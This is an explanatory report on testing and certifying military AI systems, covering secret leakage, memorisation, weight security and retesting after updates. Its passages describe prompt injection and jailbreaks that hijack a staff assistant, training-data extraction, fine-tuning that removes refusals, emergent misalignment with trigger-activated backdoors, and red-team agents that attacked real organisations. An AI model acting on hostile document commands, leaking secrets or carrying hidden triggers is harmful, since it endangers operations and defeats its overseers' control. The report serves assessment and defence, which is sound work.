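Testers can check for leaks by planting an invented marker, such as the name of a unit that doesn't exist, in a fake report. If the name turns up where it shouldn't, they have found a leak. But an AI assistant rewrites what it reads, so its summary may reveal the report's secrets without including the name. Testers should also plant an invented fact, such as that a bridge on a fictitious road can carry 43 tonnes, and ask questions that can be answered only with that fact.

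The access test should show that the software checks a user's clearance before any text reaches the model. If the software instead retrieves everything and tells the model not to reveal secrets to certain users, the only protection is that instruction, which a jailbreak or prompt injection may defeat.

A secret can also influence an answer without appearing in it. Suppose a clerk without clearance asks for the best road to a depot, and the assistant recommends a long detour because a secret report in its database describes an ambush. Searching the answer for markers would find nothing. Testers could instead ask the question many times with the report in the database and many times without it. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, secret information is reaching the clerk.

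Logs deserve particular attention because they hold every user's questions and answers in one place. The questions alone may be sensitive. For example, forty questions about the same bridge in one morning suggest a plan to cross it.

When the headquarters retires the assistant, it has to dispose of all this material. The Department of Defense guide lists the model's data, weights and test results among the things owners must dispose of, and notes that destroying the encryption keys destroys data stored in a cloud. An assessor can test this by destroying the key to a marked report and then trying to restore the report from a backup.

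### When permitted fragments add up to a secret

A clerk may have permission to read a record of a fuel delivery to a depot, a notice cancelling leave for a bridging unit, and a request for river levels on a certain date. Together, the three documents may reveal where and when an attack will begin. If the clerk asks the assistant what is happening near the depot, the answer may be secret even though every access check passes.

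A patient reader could always have pieced this together, but the assistant can do it in seconds for someone who wasn't looking for it. The Department of Defense guide tells teams to consider this risk in their data security plans and to discuss it with data owners and the authorities who decide classification, but it doesn't provide a test for it.

Checking every combination of documents in advance is impractical, since 1,000 documents contain about 166 million sets of three. Testers could instead start from a list, drawn up by the classification authorities, of conclusions that must stay secret, such as the date of an operation. Using ordinary accounts, they would try to get the assistant to state these conclusions, in a single session and through innocent-looking questions spread over several weeks. People who know the true answers would score the results. The testers should also try the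 same task with an ordinary search tool. If it takes them a day with the search tool and a minute with the assistant, the assistant has greatly increased the risk.

The safest remedy is to treat every answer as having the highest classification on the system until a person has reviewed it, but this would overwhelm the reviewers and make the assistant nearly useless to people with lower clearances. Limiting each session to one subject is less burdensome, but it also stops analysts from making the connections they wanted an assistant for. Whichever remedy the headquarters chooses, the test covers only the conclusions on the list.

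### What a model memorises

Once a model has been trained on a report, access rules on the database are no longer enough to protect the report, because the model may have memorised the text. Testers can use an extraction test to try to recover the text, or a membership test to try to establish only whether the model was trained on it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard extraction test. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), earlier research found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Staff officers often copy paragraphs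 from one report to the next, so a model trained on their reports may memorise much of the text.

A match can be misleading, because a capable model can sometimes guess text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) using OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from articles dated after its training ended.

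| Length of text to reproduce | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens was therefore just good guessing. Military reports are full of stock phrases, so short matches would probably be even less reliable as evidence of memorisation by the staff assistant.

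Cooper and colleagues propose a test that allows for guessing. The tester calculates the probability that the model would produce the suspect text, then does the same for N similar texts that it can't have seen. The result is

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the headquarters kept 999 reports out of training and four of them score as high as the suspect report, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. A tester who accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would conclude that the model had memorised the suspect report. The headquarters could make this comparison fair by choosing at random, before training, which reports to exclude. It would still have to check that the excluded reports don't quote those used in training.

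Failing to extract a report is much weaker evidence than succeeding when testing what a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, by comparing books in its training data with later books by the same authors. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet an attacker with 100,000 queries could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word, or 18.7 per cent if a few tokens could differ. The model was so unlikely to generate some memorised passages that sampling them would take several times the age of the universe. However, Cooper and colleagues mention another method that extracts some low-probability text with about as much computation as 20 samples.

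Only one of the many overlapping passages in *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data, scored higher than the comparison book. An assessor who relied on that result would wrongly conclude that the developer had never used *Killer Instinct*.

Extraction methods also keep improving. *RECAP* (2025) introduced one that scored 78 per cent higher than the best earlier method at reproducing copyrighted text. Attackers once got training text out of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts, so a model that refuses to recite a report may still contain its text. If testers extract nothing, the certificate should state which methods they used, how many queries they made and whether they had the weights.

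### Limiting what training can reveal

Differential privacy limits in advance what any test of the finished model could reveal about one record. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with one record added or removed. The training procedure M makes random choices, so it can produce many different models from the same data. Let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

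P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. This is like testing the clerk's road directions with and without the secret report, except that a proof covers every possible comparison.

Suppose ε is 2, δ is negligible, and an enemy thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the headquarters trained its model on a particular report, which is odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. The new odds are then at most 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of 7.39/106.39, or about 7 per cent.

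Both the enemy's initial confidence and ε matter. An enemy who began 50 per cent sure could become 88 per cent sure with the same model. If ε were 8, an enemy who began 1 per cent sure could become 97 per cent sure. Certifying a model as "differentially private" without giving ε therefore conveys very little.

The protection also depends on what counts as a record. If five reports describe the same informant, the limit for all five together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, enough to turn a 1 per cent suspicion into near certainty. The owner would have to treat everything about that informant as one record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

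Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and then adding random noise to the changes. This makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts, which are often the ones an intelligence officer wants. The loss of accuracy can be large. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with ε set to 2. Google reported that it performed about as well as models from roughly five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy.

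An assessor can partly check a supplier's claim. If ε is 2, a membership test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused reports can flag at most about 7.4 per cent of used ones. If a test on thousands of reports flags 20 per cent of the used ones at the same error rate, the supplier has made a mistake. A result below the limit doesn't prove the claim, because a better test might exceed it.

The guarantee covers only training. When the assistant retrieves a report from the database, the model can copy the text from its input, however carefully the supplier trained it.

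### The September 2026 instruction

The Pentagon's main new rule on keeping its data away from outside models is in the Department of War's (DoW) *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, links the rule to officials' concern that sensitive information could leak through commercial AI tools.

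Staff may not enter non-public information, such as code, diagrams or documentation, into a generative AI service unless the service is hosted on the department's own systems and the department has approved it. If an approved service is used for the department's own software development, the contract must also guarantee that the supplier won't share government data or prompts or use them to train any model outside the department, and designated authorities must be able to audit and monitor how people use the service.

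Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and include this record in the evidence for the finished product. Code.mil's *Play*, guidance on AI for Pentagon software teams, describes a draft that called such a record an AI bill of materials. For software provided as an online service, the instruction also says contracts "should" provide for the return and destruction of government data, but does not require this.

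These rules appear in the instruction's part on software development. They clearly cover a programmer who asks an AI service to repair military code. It is less clear whether the contract conditions cover the staff assistant, which summarises reports and drafts orders, so a cautious headquarters would write the same conditions into its own contract.

The ban on training also has a gap, because it applies only to public models and models outside the department. A supplier could still use one headquarters' prompts to train a model for another, whose officers might then extract information they have no clearance to see.

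Checking that a supplier keeps its promise is difficult. The headquarters could include invented facts in its prompts and later look for them in the supplier's public models. Finding one would be strong evidence of a breach, but a failed search would prove little, just as a failed extraction test does. An auditor would need to inspect the supplier's training files and the records of where they came from. The instruction expressly grants the right to audit the use of the service, which may not cover those files and records.

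### Are weights trained on secrets also secret?

The Department of Defense guide mostly leaves classification to other policies, so it doesn't settle whether weights trained on secret reports are themselves secret. The advice of Kressel and colleagues implies treating them as secret. The case for doing so is that no test can show that the reports have left no trace in the weights, and nobody can recall the weights once an enemy has copied them.

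The argument against classifying the whole model is that it may retain nothing useful from any one report, as *Killer Instinct* suggests. Classification would then make the model harder to share and repair without protecting much. Differential privacy would be the best evidence for a lower classification, but someone would have to decide how large a rise in an enemy's confidence is acceptable. Differential privacy would also do little to protect a fact that appears in hundreds of reports.

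On present evidence, the owner should follow Kressel and colleagues and classify the weights higher than any single report if the reports are more sensitive together than separately. The owner should be equally cautious about who can use the model, since anyone who can question it might extract a report.

The headquarters can avoid much of the problem by keeping secrets out of the weights. It can leave the supplier's model as delivered and put secret reports only in the database. If the model needs further training, the headquarters can store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the software loads alongside the original weights. The adapter would be secret, but engineers could still repair and replace the original model on a less sensitive network.

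### Stealing the weights

The US research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal an advanced AI model's weights, including hacking, bribery, hidden devices and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, based on interviews with security specialists and AI company staff, with each level meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
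|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access logs and login checks that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Central control of encryption keys and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted ways of using the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
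| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for the most tightly held intelligence, and eight independent layers |

In this scheme, SL3 includes the NIST requirements behind CMMC Level 2 as one measure among many, so a supplier that had passed a full CMMC Level 2 assessment would have shown only part of what SL3 requires. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

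They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave, which can make a large model slow to steal. Suppose the staff assistant's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second. A thief using the whole connection continuously would need about 230 days. The drone classifier's weights might take up only 50 megabytes, which could be copied at the same rate in just over eight minutes. The enemy could also shoot down the drone and take the computer. A small model in the field therefore needs different protection, such as encrypted storage and tamper-resistant hardware.

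The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, has since based a draft standard on RAND's levels. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It covers the measures that take longest to prepare and presents them as additions to NIST's catalogue of controls, so an assessor could check them through much the same process as for an ATO.

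The draft places all systems that use the weights directly in a "weight enclave", a network inside a larger one with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only software that staff have tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Staff enter through double doors that admit one person at a time, and critical operations need approval from two people. The draft also calls for AI processors that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial processors do not meet this requirement.

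### What similar protection would demand of a laboratory

Section 1513's strictest tier could require much less than SL5, because its benchmark is national security systems, some of which do not hold the most closely guarded intelligence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers protect unreleased weights with established NIST security standards, which is much more familiar work for a company than building an isolated network.

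If the Pentagon did aim for a security level near the top, a commercial laboratory would have to change its buildings, hardware and staffing. Buildings and new processors take years, and Thiergart and colleagues want preparation to begin now so that laboratories can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Vetting staff may be harder, because a company can't investigate its employees as a government can. The draft sets out five grades of private vetting but leaves open whether they would be enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

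The most serious conflict is with the laboratory's business of selling access to its model over the internet. RAND didn't think standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A well-guarded military copy wouldn't help if the same weights also ran on the laboratory's public servers, since a thief would take the less protected copy. A certificate would have to cover every copy of the weights, or the military would have to buy a model that the laboratory doesn't offer to the public. Neither problem arises with an open-weight model, because anyone can already download it, but an adapter trained on secret reports would still need protection.

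An assessor could test how well the model weights are protected by having the company put a decoy file of the same size inside the enclave and give a red team an ordinary engineer's user account. The assessor would record how much of the file the team got out, by what route, and how long the defenders took to notice. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) already includes repeated attempts to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools.

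Section 1513 also covers details of the methods and algorithms behind a model, which are harder to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to this knowledge and identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain it. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it, because some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Limiting how fast data can leave the building won't stop an engineer from telling someone about a training method.

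## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Test results describe the version tested, and both example systems will change afterwards. The drone classifier's maker will retrain it on new pictures, and the staff assistant's supplier may replace its model several times a year. After each change, the authorizing official has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### When is it still the same system?

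A fingerprint shows whether a model file has changed, but it doesn't reliably show whether the certificate is still valid. If the maker rounds the classifier's weights slightly differently, the fingerprint changes, even though the classifier may label every truck as before. Connecting the staff assistant to the mail system can make it far more dangerous without changing its weights or fingerprint.

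The assurance case is a better guide because it states what each claim depends on. The claim about painted panels depends on the drone's camera and model staying the same. If the camera is replaced, that claim needs checking again, but the records of who labelled the training pictures are still valid.

| Change | Who can see it | Earlier evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The military if it holds the file, otherwise only the supplier | Nearly all behavioural tests, backdoor searches and provenance records |
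| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | Whoever did the training | Behavioural tests, memorisation tests and perhaps the classification level |
| Standing instructions | The firm that set up the assistant | Tests of prompt injection, jailbreaks and overreach |
| Tools | The system's owner | Any claim about what a hijacked assistant can do |
| Retrieved documents | Database managers, though nobody reads them all | Hijacking rates, leak tests and tests of what fragments add up to |
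| Supplier-side filters | Only the supplier | Attack success rates and counts of refused tasks |
| The world outside | Nobody at first, then users | Accuracy, robustness and assumptions about the enemy |

Changes to supplier-side filters are the easiest to miss. These filters run on the supplier's computers and block certain requests or replies, so the supplier can tighten or loosen them without changing the model. The headquarters could send the same 200 questions every night and look for shifts in the answers. That would probably reveal that a filter had started blocking reports about explosives, but not that it had become weaker against an attack the questions don't cover. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of any change to the filters.

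The documents change every day, and nobody can retest the assistant each time a report arrives. A certificate can instead name the sources the testers accounted for, such as maintenance reports by the unit's own mechanics. A new source, such as captured papers, would then count as a change.

A system can also get worse when nobody has altered it, which engineers call drift. This can happen when snow arrives, the enemy buys different trucks, or the drone moves to a new front. To detect drift, analysts could take a random sample of 500 vehicles each month and compare the classifier's labels with what was there. A classifier that is still 95 per cent accurate will score below 93 per cent in only about one month in fifty, so a score that low is a good reason to investigate. The classifier's confidence is a weaker signal, because a painted panel may cause it to give a wrong label with high confidence.

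### Small changes with wide effects

Retesting would be cheap if engineers had to check only the behaviour they meant to change. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that this isn't safe.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. More worryingly for an honest user, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the model's refusals, though less severely.

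In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as how to write insecure code.

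They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger. Without the trigger it seemed normal, so it could easily have passed a retest.

Later work found the same effect with other training data and much smaller changes to the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time from models trained on bad advice about subjects such as medicine. The smallest possible kind of adapter was enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 per cent when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. OpenAI's researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely repair such a model.

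Most of these training sets contained deliberately bad examples, unlike a headquarters' own summaries. The experiments also measured harmful answers rather than obedience to hidden instructions. They don't show that a new adapter will make the staff assistant easier to hijack, but they make it unsafe to assume that training on one task affects only that task. An adapter trained only to improve the format of summaries should therefore also go through the tests for prompt injection and overreach.

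Replacing the whole model can change more, and an official can't assume that the update is either safer or more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks far more often than its predecessor in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Google's newer model, however, resisted hijacking better than its older one.

### Freezing the version

The simplest rule is to certify one version and allow no other. A fingerprint check is enough to enforce this, and the evidence stays valid until the surroundings change. The rule suits the drone classifier, which runs on the drone's own computer. It suits the staff assistant only if the military holds the weights, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can retire the certified version.

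A frozen model keeps its known faults. Freezing it also gives the enemy more time to study it, and a panel or document that works against it once will probably keep working.

Freezing a certified system conflicts with the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

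On a close reading, this order requires CDAO and the suppliers to make it possible to change models within 30 days. It doesn't require every headquarters to do so, and it doesn't exempt new models from testing. An official who kept a certified version for another month would not obviously be disobeying it. But Hegseth also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", so an official who waits should expect to explain why.

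### What retesting costs

Retesting every new version keeps the evidence current, but the amount of testing needed depends on how small a change the testers want to detect. Suppose the certified assistant follows the instructions in 1 per cent of hostile documents, and the official wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2 per cent. That rise would increase an enemy's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 63 to 87 per cent.

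The testers run n attacks on each version and compare the success rates. If nothing has changed, they want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the rate really has doubled, they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of runs per version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With rates of 1 and 2 per cent,

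n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001,

or about 2,300. The testers therefore need about 4,600 runs, or half that if they can reuse the old version's results from the same attacks in the same conditions. Smaller changes and rarer failures cost much more:

| Change in attack success | Independent runs per version |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
| From 1% to 1.5% | About 7,700 |
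| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

These figures assume that every run is independent. If the testers run each of 100 hostile documents 23 times, they learn less, because runs with the same document tend to end the same way. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per document and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 5.4, and the 2,300 runs give about as much information as 430 independent ones. Using the same documents on both versions recovers some of the lost information, because a document that easily fools one version will often fool the other.

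Finding new attacks takes up more of a 30-day deadline than running the tests. If each run takes two minutes, 2,300 runs take just over three days on one machine and less than four hours on twenty. New attacks are needed because those written for the old version may miss the new version's weaknesses, and CAISI's early tests showed how much better attacks written for a particular model can work. A 30-day schedule could allow three days for the automated runs, two or three weeks for new attacks, and the rest for a trial with officers and the official's decision. That would be tight for one model, and several releases in the same month would overwhelm most test teams.

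The drone classifier is slower to retest in the field. At 100 passes a day, 2,300 passes over a single panel design would take 23 days. The maker could run most of the comparison on a computer and fly only over the most successful designs, since digital tests predicted the physical results well in the street experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a system is tested after each of twelve updates in a year, and none of them makes a real difference, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. Testers should therefore respond to an alarm by first running a larger test, unless the suspected failure is too dangerous to leave in place while they work.

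### Approving changes in advance

An official could avoid fully reassessing each routine update by approving a limited range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the device together with the maker's predetermined change control plan, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change the plan describes. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022.

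A plan has three parts, which could work for the drone classifier as follows:

| Part | What it contains | Possible entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance they must reach | Retraining up to four times a year on new pictures of the same vehicle types from the same camera |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | At least 94 per cent accuracy at sites absent from the training data, and no panel from a new adaptive attack that works on more than 5 per cent of passes |
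| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks | Winter pictures may weaken summer performance, so the tests cover both seasons |

If a retrained classifier passes, the maker installs it and records the change. If it fails, or if the maker wants to add a new vehicle type, the advance approval doesn't apply. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, failing to meet the pass marks may count as a deviation from the plan. A maker that deviates can face seizure of the device or a court injunction. The Pentagon would need contract terms with a similar effect, because an authorizing official can remove a model from a network but can't fine its maker.

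The same edition recommends telling users that a device has such a plan and what each update has changed. An officer who has learned which kinds of truck the classifier confuses would need to know when that has changed.

The agency also accepts plans under which a device learns automatically while in use. The military should be more cautious, because an enemy who controls what the drone's camera sees could feed the classifier misleading examples, and an advance approval would let the poisoned version go into service.

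FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) says that the agency wants a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test. A plan for the staff assistant that covered "the supplier's next model" would fail this standard, because nobody can specify in advance how that model will behave. The plan could instead cover a new summary template or a different way of compressing the same weights. Advance approval is therefore much more useful for the classifier than for the model swaps that the AI strategy is meant to speed up.

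A long series of permitted changes could still add up to a large one. Suppose five updates each raise the assistant's attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points, from 1 to 2 per cent in all. A test with 2,300 runs has at most about a 10 per cent chance of detecting any one step. If the testers compare the fifth update with the originally certified version, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the total rise. Similarly, under US device law, a maker that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device must use the version from before any changes under that device's plan.

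Under the Common Criteria scheme for security products, the maker of a certified product writes an impact analysis after changing it, and the national authority decides whether the change is minor or major. The authority extends the certificate without a new evaluation if the change is minor, while a major change sends the product back to a laboratory for evaluation. Retraining an AI model should normally count as a major change, even if it alters only one file, because it can affect everything the model does. The European Union's version of the scheme also provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when threats have changed, which would suit a classifier that faces a newly published attack.

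FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews commercial cloud services, relies more on the provider. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider itself decides what kind of change it is making:

- A change to a different class of certification requires a new assessment.
- A routine recurring change follows the lightest rules.
- A transformative change follows the strictest of the notification rules.
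- Any other significant change is adaptive.

FedRAMP lets providers make most significant changes without advance government approval and expects agencies using the service to account for the risk. An earlier text of the rules gave providers ten business days after finishing an adaptive change to report it, and advised them to involve an outside assessor in a transformative one. A 2025 FedRAMP draft defined an adaptive change as one that adjusts existing components or functions. A supplier could argue that a new version of the same model fits that definition, and the headquarters might then not hear of it until two weeks after its officers began using it. In a public preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP kept the power to require providers under a formal corrective action plan to get advance approval. A military contract could require advance notice of every model change from the start.

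### Continuous authorization

Continuous authorization shifts approval from each version of the software to the organisation that produces it. Carroll traces the idea to 2018, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, got permission to release updates from an approved development process without a new ATO for each one. The Department of Defense (2022) extended the approach across the department in a February memo.

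The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets out what a software factory, a team with an approved set of development tools, must show. The factory must already have an authority to operate (ATO) with no "High" or "Very High" findings. It must monitor its systems continuously, with automatic triggers tied to approved thresholds, and give the authorizing official live access to the results. It must list the components in every product that passes through its tools and show how its control gates stop software that fails a check. An outside team must try to break into the development and operational environments within 90 days, and then every year.

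If monitoring reveals a problem that exceeds the agreed thresholds, the cyber defenders or the assessor can start a review. The department's chief information security officer may then revoke the continuous authorization, and the system can return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official agrees. For an AI system, the original ATO may rest on tests of a model that the factory replaced five versions ago, so returning to that ATO should also require returning to that model or running new tests on the current one.

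CDAO's *Risk Management* page refers AI teams to the criteria, but they contain nothing about AI models. Officials could adapt them by adding control gates for behaviour. One gate might block a new version of the assistant if 2,300 attacks succeed significantly more often against it than against the certified version. Without such gates, the dashboard could show every server fully patched while the assistant follows instructions in more hostile documents than it did the week before.

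The Department of War's Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct of September 2025 makes continuous monitoring the norm. It divides a system's life into five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when the system joins the network, and live dashboards and alerts are added during operations. The construct's ten principles include automation, critical controls, a "constant ATO posture" and tests informed by real threats, but the announcement sets no rules specific to AI. Carroll expects the construct to work best for cloud software in standard packages and doubts that it will fit systems such as drone swarms. If Carroll is right, the staff assistant would benefit more than the classifier, because the classifier's drone may be out of contact for most of its mission.

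Carroll proposes continuous red teaming by AI agents. Once a system meets the most important controls, its owners would stop treating the rest as a checklist, and the agents would test it without warning throughout its life. Programmes would pay for this from a fixed share of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates. Contractors could earn bonuses for fixing the weaknesses the agents find, and officials could set rules that automatically remove systems whose owners ignore known weaknesses.

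The proposal suits the staff assistant because an automated attacker could keep planting new hostile documents in a copy of the assistant's database. The attacker would improve over time, so a rising success rate might mean either a weaker assistant or better attacks. Testers should therefore run a fixed set of attacks alongside the changing ones. If only the new attacks succeed more often, restoring an earlier version of the assistant probably won't help.

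Carroll acknowledges that staff may trust the results too readily, that the AI may be wrong, and that a collection of weaknesses across many systems would be valuable to an enemy. She also wants safeguards to keep the red-team agents from turning against the systems they test. Agents in cybersecurity exercises attacked real organisations in the incidents of July 2026, so this is a practical concern. The agents should attack an isolated copy wherever possible, although a copy may differ from the real system.

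The Army has started to automate part of the ATO process. Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Companies can submit code to the Army's development platform, even before bidding for a contract, and the platform checks it in isolated enclaves against Army standards in near-real time. The Army plans to add leading AI models to strengthen the security tools, combine the tools' reports and help decide which faults to fix first.

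The Army says it is making the requirements easier to test against, not lowering them. This could save months for ordinary software. But Mitchell describes checks on code, and most of what the staff assistant does depends on its weights, so an update could pass every check and still make the assistant easier to hijack.

### An urgent fix that changes behaviour

A security update can make a system worse. Suppose researchers publish a prompt that makes the staff assistant's model forward whatever document it has just read. Two days later, the supplier releases a version trained to ignore commands in documents. The attack no longer works, but the new version sometimes ignores genuine orders too, and omits lines such as "do not cross before 0400" from its summaries.

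If the headquarters has frozen the version, it keeps a model that anyone who has read the publication can hijack. If it must complete a full retest first, it stays exposed for weeks, and the new version would still score excellently on a test made up only of attacks. To find the lines missing from the summaries, the testers have to compare them with the original reports.

A list of preapproved changes probably won't include this fix, because nobody foresaw it. If the list does allow security retraining and sets a pass mark for keeping orders in summaries, the update will fail, and the headquarters will learn why within days. Exempting security fixes would be worse than having no list. The 2025 FedRAMP draft excluded vulnerability repairs from its definition of a significant change. That is sensible for a web server patch, but it could let this update in without any notice.

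Continuous authorization would get the fix into service fastest. The scans would stay clean and the attack would fail, so no alert would reach the official. The omissions would continue until an officer happened to read an original report.

The headquarters could do better by combining the rules. It should switch off outgoing mail within the hour, since ordinary software enforces that limit whatever the model does. It can then run a short emergency test of the new version, covering the published attack, its obvious variations and ordinary work. A few officers could compare 150 summaries with their originals in a day, and if the new version drops an order from 2 per cent of summaries, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one omission.

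The official could then either install the update with a warning to read the originals, or keep the old version with its mail tool switched off until the supplier offers another update. Using the old version with the mail tool on would restore the original weakness.

### Triggers for retesting, rollback, suspension and withdrawal

The owner and the authorizing official should agree before deployment on what will happen when something changes, because it is hard to take a useful system away from a unit during an operation. Retesting lets the system keep running while testers repeat the tests whose results the change has put in doubt. Rollback restores the last certified version. Suspension stops the system, or one of its functions, until someone finds the cause of a problem. Withdrawal ends the certificate, and the system needs a new assessment before it can return to service.

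The thresholds below are illustrations, and an official would set them according to the mission.

| Action | Drone classifier | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | New terrain or season, a new published attack on similar models, or a monthly accuracy check below 93 per cent | New instructions, tools, filters or document sources, or a new attack that works on a similar commercial model |
| Test before use | Any new weights, camera or compression method | Any new weights or adapter |
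| Roll back | An update in service fails a pass mark that the certified version met | Attacks succeed significantly more often than against the certified version, or summaries lose orders |
| Suspend | The model file's fingerprint doesn't match, the weights leak, or the enemy has a panel that works on more than one pass in twenty | The assistant takes any unauthorised action, or the supplier can't say which version it is running |
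| Withdraw | Investigators find a backdoor, or the military starts to use the labels for a different purpose, such as choosing targets | The supplier repeatedly changes the model without notice, or the mission moves from maintenance reports to captured papers |

A leak of the classifier's weights belongs in the table even though it doesn't change the classifier, because it makes a successful panel much easier to design. The loss of a drone should have the same consequence if its computer survives and the enemy could read the weights from it.

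The assistant has a lower threshold for suspension because one message can do irreversible harm. With an expected failure rate of 1 per cent, a single hijacking does not prove that the system has changed, but it shows that an enemy has a document that can hijack the assistant and may use it again. The headquarters can suspend the tools first and let officers keep searching reports and reading summaries, with a warning that the summaries may be false.

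Rollback works only if the old version is still available. The military should keep a signed copy of the certified weights, with the instructions, tools and settings that the testers used, and practise restoring them. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require it to keep the certified version running for an agreed period. Before restoring an old version, the headquarters must check whether the update it is removing fixed a security fault.

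Each trigger needs a named person who can act on it. The authorizing official may be busy with other systems or asleep when the assistant sends the movement orders, so the duty officer should have standing permission to switch off the assistant's tools at once and report afterwards. Only the official should decide whether to switch them back on.

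## The case for and against compulsory outside assessment

A supplier could run all of these tests itself and send the military the results. Compelling it to admit outside assessors makes sense only if four premises are true:

1. Suppliers' own declarations are unreliable.
2. Outsiders can find what suppliers miss.
3. Passing the assessment predicts security in use.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in money, lost suppliers and delay.

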